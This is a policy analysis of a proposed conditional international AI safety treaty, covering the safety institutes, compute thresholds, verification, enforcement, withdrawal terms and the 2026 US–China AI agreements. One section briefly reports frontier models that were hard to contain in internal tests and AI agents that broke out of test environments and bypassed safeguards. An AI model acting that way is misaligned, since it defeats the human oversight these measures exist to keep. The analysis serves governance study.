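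The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and part of the Commerce Department, is in a weaker position. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Barten stressed that the institutes are independent of the labs, but they are not independent of their governments. A government that wants to lead in AI may not want its institute to stop the country's best model.

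American testing is voluntary as well. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but had still not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The treaty would need mandatory audits and results that China can check, and this framework provides neither.

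China is an even bigger uncertainty. Barten's 2024 article listed it among the countries with an institute. The paper he co-wrote a few months later found that China had no official national institute, only five institutions that together did similar work. Someone would have to decide which of the five could halt a Chinese model. The paper also does not explain what happens if an American and a Chinese institute reach different verdicts on the same model.

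### The "race to the brink"

A conditional treaty lets developers continue until somebody recognises the danger. One reader of Barten's article asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. The large safety margin Barten suggested in reply to Fleming partly answers this, but it only protects if progress is steady enough for the institutes to anticipate the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance could use up a two-year margin between one evaluation and the next.

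Scher and colleagues would halt training at a much lower threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, and inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP.

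Besides the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do, they give three reasons for not waiting:

- Once a dangerous model exists, simply running it may cause a catastrophe. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive.
- A model that can automate AI research could find more efficient algorithms, which would make limits on hardware less effective.
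- AI chips keep spreading, and states may build secret facilities, so an agreement becomes harder to verify each year.

The most damaging point for Barten's treaty is that a finished model can be dangerous simply to run. The 2025 paper requires only that development stop. A pause prevents the model from becoming more dangerous, but the developer could go on using the version that alarmed the institute, or somebody could steal it. If the institute waited for strong proof of danger before pausing development, governments would also need to prevent the existing model from being used or stolen.

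MIRI's agreement also allows a pause based on judgement. Its technical body could stop an approved run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a lower threshold than unacceptable risk. But it would make these judgements only about models below 10²⁴ FLOP, where Scher and colleagues expect little danger with current algorithms and a mistake should be survivable. No judgement is needed above that level. Barten's treaty relies on judgement for the most powerful models, where a mistake could be irreversible.

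Scher and colleagues admit that stopping early under their MIRI agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, restrict research and might have to last for decades. Barten argued in TIME that his treaty would not restrict existing models or narrow systems for tasks such as climate modelling or finding medicines. MIRI's agreement would also permit the use of existing models and make exceptions for activities such as medical technology. The two plans differ mainly over new general models that are more capable than today's but not yet dangerous. If many such models would be useful, Barten's treaty would preserve large benefits that MIRI's would give up.

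They also differ in what they ask of politicians now. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Compulsory audits could serve as an early stage. But an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends against smaller steps that only preserve the option of stopping. Its drafters thought the situation was already out of hand and might not become much clearer before it was too late.

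### How far away the danger is

In 2024, Barten thought it was acceptable to wait because he believed that "all current AI is far below loss of control level". Two years later, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

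These accounts are anonymous, and neither company has published the tests behind them. A model that is hard to contain in a test has not permanently escaped human control, and the sources did not claim that any internal model had surpassed people in virtually every field. But the accounts fit with public incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee refers to AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Barten's premise may have been right when he wrote it, but it is no longer a safe assumption.

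The benefits have grown along with the danger. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. If MIRI's limits had taken effect in 2025, they would almost certainly have prevented anyone from training such a model. But this is also the class of model that worries the companies' employees, so few models may be both more useful than the public ones and comfortably safe.

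The treaty's audits would at least have covered these models, because they take place during development, whether or not a model is released. Whether the institutes would have paused the models depends on the burden of proof. If Mills's sources are right, an institute that had to be convinced of a model's safety would already have had grounds to pause several of them, while one that had to establish unacceptable risk might still be testing them.

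## Legal form, enforcement and the consent of the United States and China

If the institutes find a model too dangerous, a government still has to make the developer stop, and other governments have to be able to check that the developer has stopped. How firmly governments commit to this depends on the kind of agreement they sign.

### A treaty and its alternatives

Most people who propose compute thresholds and audits want a treaty to enforce them. Scholefield and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example. A UN conference approved the agency's statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened its role. A treaty binds its members under international law, but countries are slow to negotiate and ratify one. Some proposals therefore start with two countries, and PauseAI puts the United States and China first, followed by the EU.

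José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, in which states first agree on aims and general duties and later fill in the details through protocols. The UN climate convention works this way. This form lets states make firm commitments where they agree and looser ones where the science or the politics is unsettled. Villalobos and Maas accept that such a convention might be too broad, so they would have it list the protocols at the start, set a timetable for negotiating each, and create an international institution to verify compliance.

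The conditional treaty resembles a framework convention in that the institutes would supply the threshold later. But the audits and the duty to pause would apply from the start, and AI's speed is a good reason for that. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, by contrast, required no emissions cuts and only committed its members to research what to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that AI develops too fast for this approach and restrictions should already be in place during the first stage.

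Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organisation to certify states that comply with international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so governments that stayed out would lose markets. This could work without a treaty, since the International Organization for Standardization already influences national regulation through standards that no treaty imposes.

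Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, like Huw Roberts and colleagues, doubt that countries will agree on a treaty or a new institution soon. They cite rivalry between states and the different policies of the United States, China and the EU. They would strengthen what already exists, including the G7, the UN, standards bodies, AI summits and the safety institutes. Klein and Patrick expect short-term progress to consist of non-binding agreements and declarations of principle, which could lead to firmer agreements.

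Scholefield and colleagues choose a treaty because the risks are severe and no country can contain them within its borders. These reasons explain why a voluntary code would be too weak, but they don't make a treaty easier to obtain. They concede that governments and the public may first have to change how they see the risk, which might happen only after AI has caused concrete harm. In the meantime, they want countries to introduce security audits, customer checks and incident reporting through their own laws. Supporters of voluntary coordination could accept most of these measures.

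### How rivals would check on each other

Barten wrote in TIME that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would have an interest in verifying each other's compliance. A reader asked, "How, exactly?" The hosts of the London Futurists podcast raised the same difficulty in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty*, an episode with Barten. They said that many parties would be strongly tempted to cheat and that cheating may be hard to detect.

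Scholefield and colleagues rank four groups of methods by feasibility. The table lists them from least to most feasible, and its last column describes what each method could reveal about a pause.

| Method | What it involves | Could it confirm that one model's training had stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware mechanisms | Identifiers in chips, recorded in an international registry, and firmware that detects unauthorised clusters | Possibly, after more research |
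| Inspections | Routine visits, and challenge visits when one state suspects another | Yes, if inspectors can see what the chips are running |
| Remote sensing | Satellite and infrared images of data centres, and records of energy use | Only if the whole site shut down |
| Customs and financial intelligence | Tracing shipments of chips and the payments for them | No |

The most feasible verification methods are the least useful for checking a pause. Customs records and satellite images can help a rival estimate how much computing power a country has and where it is. But a data centre training a model that the pause forbids looks much the same from outside as one training a permitted model or answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, a rival needs inspectors inside the building or chips that report what they are computing.

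AI inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can make challenge inspections when members suspect a violation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten suggest that an international body might carry out AI inspections, since each side would suspect the other's inspectors. The hardware mechanisms are further off, and governments might have to modify or replace chips already in use. Finke describes a more ambitious version from 2025 research, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. He hopes someone builds such a system, but he assumes in his own analysis that signatories cannot halt each other's development.

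Cloud companies could provide some of the missing detail. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that American providers check their customers, much as banks do. A provider would report who each customer was and what it intended to do, and flag any that matched a government's high-risk profile. The treaty would add reports of how much compute each customer used, so that an authority could spot a training run approaching the threshold. Providers could also refuse to serve a developer without a licence, as Trager and colleagues suggest. But these checks would not cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer could avoid detection by switching providers partway through a run unless somebody added up the reports.

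The threshold also affects how easily a developer can hide a training run. At the speed MIRI estimates for Nvidia's H100 chips, a four-month run would need about 9,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 900 for 10²⁵ and 90 for 10²⁴. Customs checks and satellite images have a fair chance of revealing 9,000 chips, but 90 would fit in a dozen servers. A low threshold would cover efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 but would be the hardest to enforce.

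Chip tracing will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build up domestic production. He thought the companies were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). For now, the United States and China could each roughly estimate the other's computing power, but neither could confirm from outside that the other had stopped training a particular model.

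### Who can stop a model

The abstract of the 2025 paper describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". The recommendations make the states parties responsible for enforcement, including any pause. The two statements are consistent if the institutes decide when a pause is due and the developer's home state orders it, but that arrangement fails if the state rejects the institutes' decision.

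Suppose the American institute finds that the country's leading model poses an unacceptable risk, and the White House rejects the finding because it does not want to lose its lead of about seven months over China's best model. The treaty obliges the United States to pause the model, but the government refuses to act and the institute has no power to give the company orders.

China could object, but the proposal includes no tribunal, vote or penalty. Finke writes that under most international agreements, a violation might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions. China could impose sanctions of its own, or let its developers resume work on any models it had paused. Letting them resume would in practice end the treaty just when a dangerous model was in development.

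Washington could dismiss a Chinese institute's finding more easily still, because the Chinese testers would probably not have had access to the model's weights.

Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they can halt each other's infrastructure. Reputation has some value, especially while countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with other countries. But a government that expected a model to give it a decisive advantage would probably accept the damage to its reputation.

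Negotiators could at least make a refusal to comply harder to disguise. The treaty could require development to stop as soon as an institute makes an adverse finding, and let the state appeal afterwards to a panel of institutes from several countries. A government that let training continue would then be openly breaking the treaty, even if it disputed the test results.

### Ending a pause and leaving the treaty

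The recommendations do not explain how a pause ends. Presumably the institute would lift it once the risk was acceptable, but the developer may have to retrain the model to reduce the risk, and retraining counts as development. Unless the treaty allowed supervised work on a paused model, some pauses could never end.

The recommendations also do not explain how a state could withdraw. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. This strict rule could discourage governments from signing, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

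Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None specifies an achievement, such as the end of the danger, that would terminate the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave before such a goal is met. The table gives the terms of five of these agreements.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Two years | Several members broke its terms or its spirit, and Japan gave notice |
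| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | No member has left, but some accuse others of violations |
| START, 1991, on nuclear arms | 15 years | Six months | The Soviet Union collapsed, and later treaties followed |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, extended by five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No fixed end | One year, after an initial three | The United States left, rejoined and withdrew again |

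Some treaties allow a country to withdraw only if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of that treaty's members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

Finke recommends that an agreement limiting AI last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

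Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

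His analysis assumes a cap on training compute that members raise in steps, so the five-year term does not suit Barten's treaty well. That treaty restricts only models that an institute finds too dangerous, and there is no obvious date on which audits should end. The notice period could apply to either agreement, but in Barten's treaty it would create a loophole. A government whose best model was under a pause could give notice and let training resume four months later. Requiring the government to cite extraordinary events would not help much if it could cite the pause itself. The treaty could close the loophole by keeping any existing pause in force after a state withdraws, though other countries would still have to enforce it.

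### Why the leading countries would agree

Scholefield and colleagues consider three inducements and favour two, benefit-sharing and trade restrictions, over a joint research programme. Benefit-sharing would give other countries AI technology and resources in return for joining, and might also help the leading countries win customers abroad. Trade restrictions would follow the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. The EU AI Act already has a similar effect because it keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the European market.

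The case for using trade draws on *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 *PNAS* paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 strongest in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In other fields, including security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve a treaty's results.

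By that standard, the conditional treaty has poor prospects as it stands, because it concerns security and has no penalties. Trade restrictions would add penalties, but it would still be a security treaty, and the success of treaties that regulate tariffs may be weak evidence of whether states would stop a valuable AI project.

A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary objected that dominant players are hard to persuade to give up an advantage or accept burdens they consider disproportionate. The reader compared AI with carbon emissions, where large economies have resisted meaningful measures. Trade and benefit-sharing do little to answer this objection. If the United States and China closed their markets to countries outside the treaty, most others would have a strong reason to join, but nobody could put the same pressure on both the United States and China.

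The comparison with carbon is weaker if a government believes it could lose control of its own models, because pausing a dangerous model would mainly protect its own country, whereas cutting emissions mostly benefits others. The leading countries are therefore more likely to join out of fear than for access to markets, which is another reason the institutes' findings have to be convincing.

Barten's 2025 appeal also offered Beijing the prospect of governing computing power on equal terms. American policy has since moved the other way. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators had said in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that further controls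 would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Just before the first summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [US Department of Justice]!", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

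The summit nevertheless produced two agreements on AI. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced both a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but Beijing said only that it "respects" it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

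Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what the two sides would tell each other.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails, but quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump also warned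 in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding covers how armies use AI, while Barten's treaty would cover how they develop it, so an army could involve a human in every decision and still train a model that no institute had examined.

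None of these agreements fulfils any of the treaty's five provisions. The leaders announced no compute threshold, audits, customer checks or inspections, and neither promised to pause a model. Scholefield and colleagues recommend using incident reports to build support for a treaty, and the incident channel is the closest step to that groundwork. But they would require companies to report harm, while the channel only lets the two governments talk.

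Events so far fit Klein and Patrick's expectation of non-binding agreements and general principles. But within two months Trump went from rejecting guardrails to accepting minimal ones, so negotiators at least have something to define. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.
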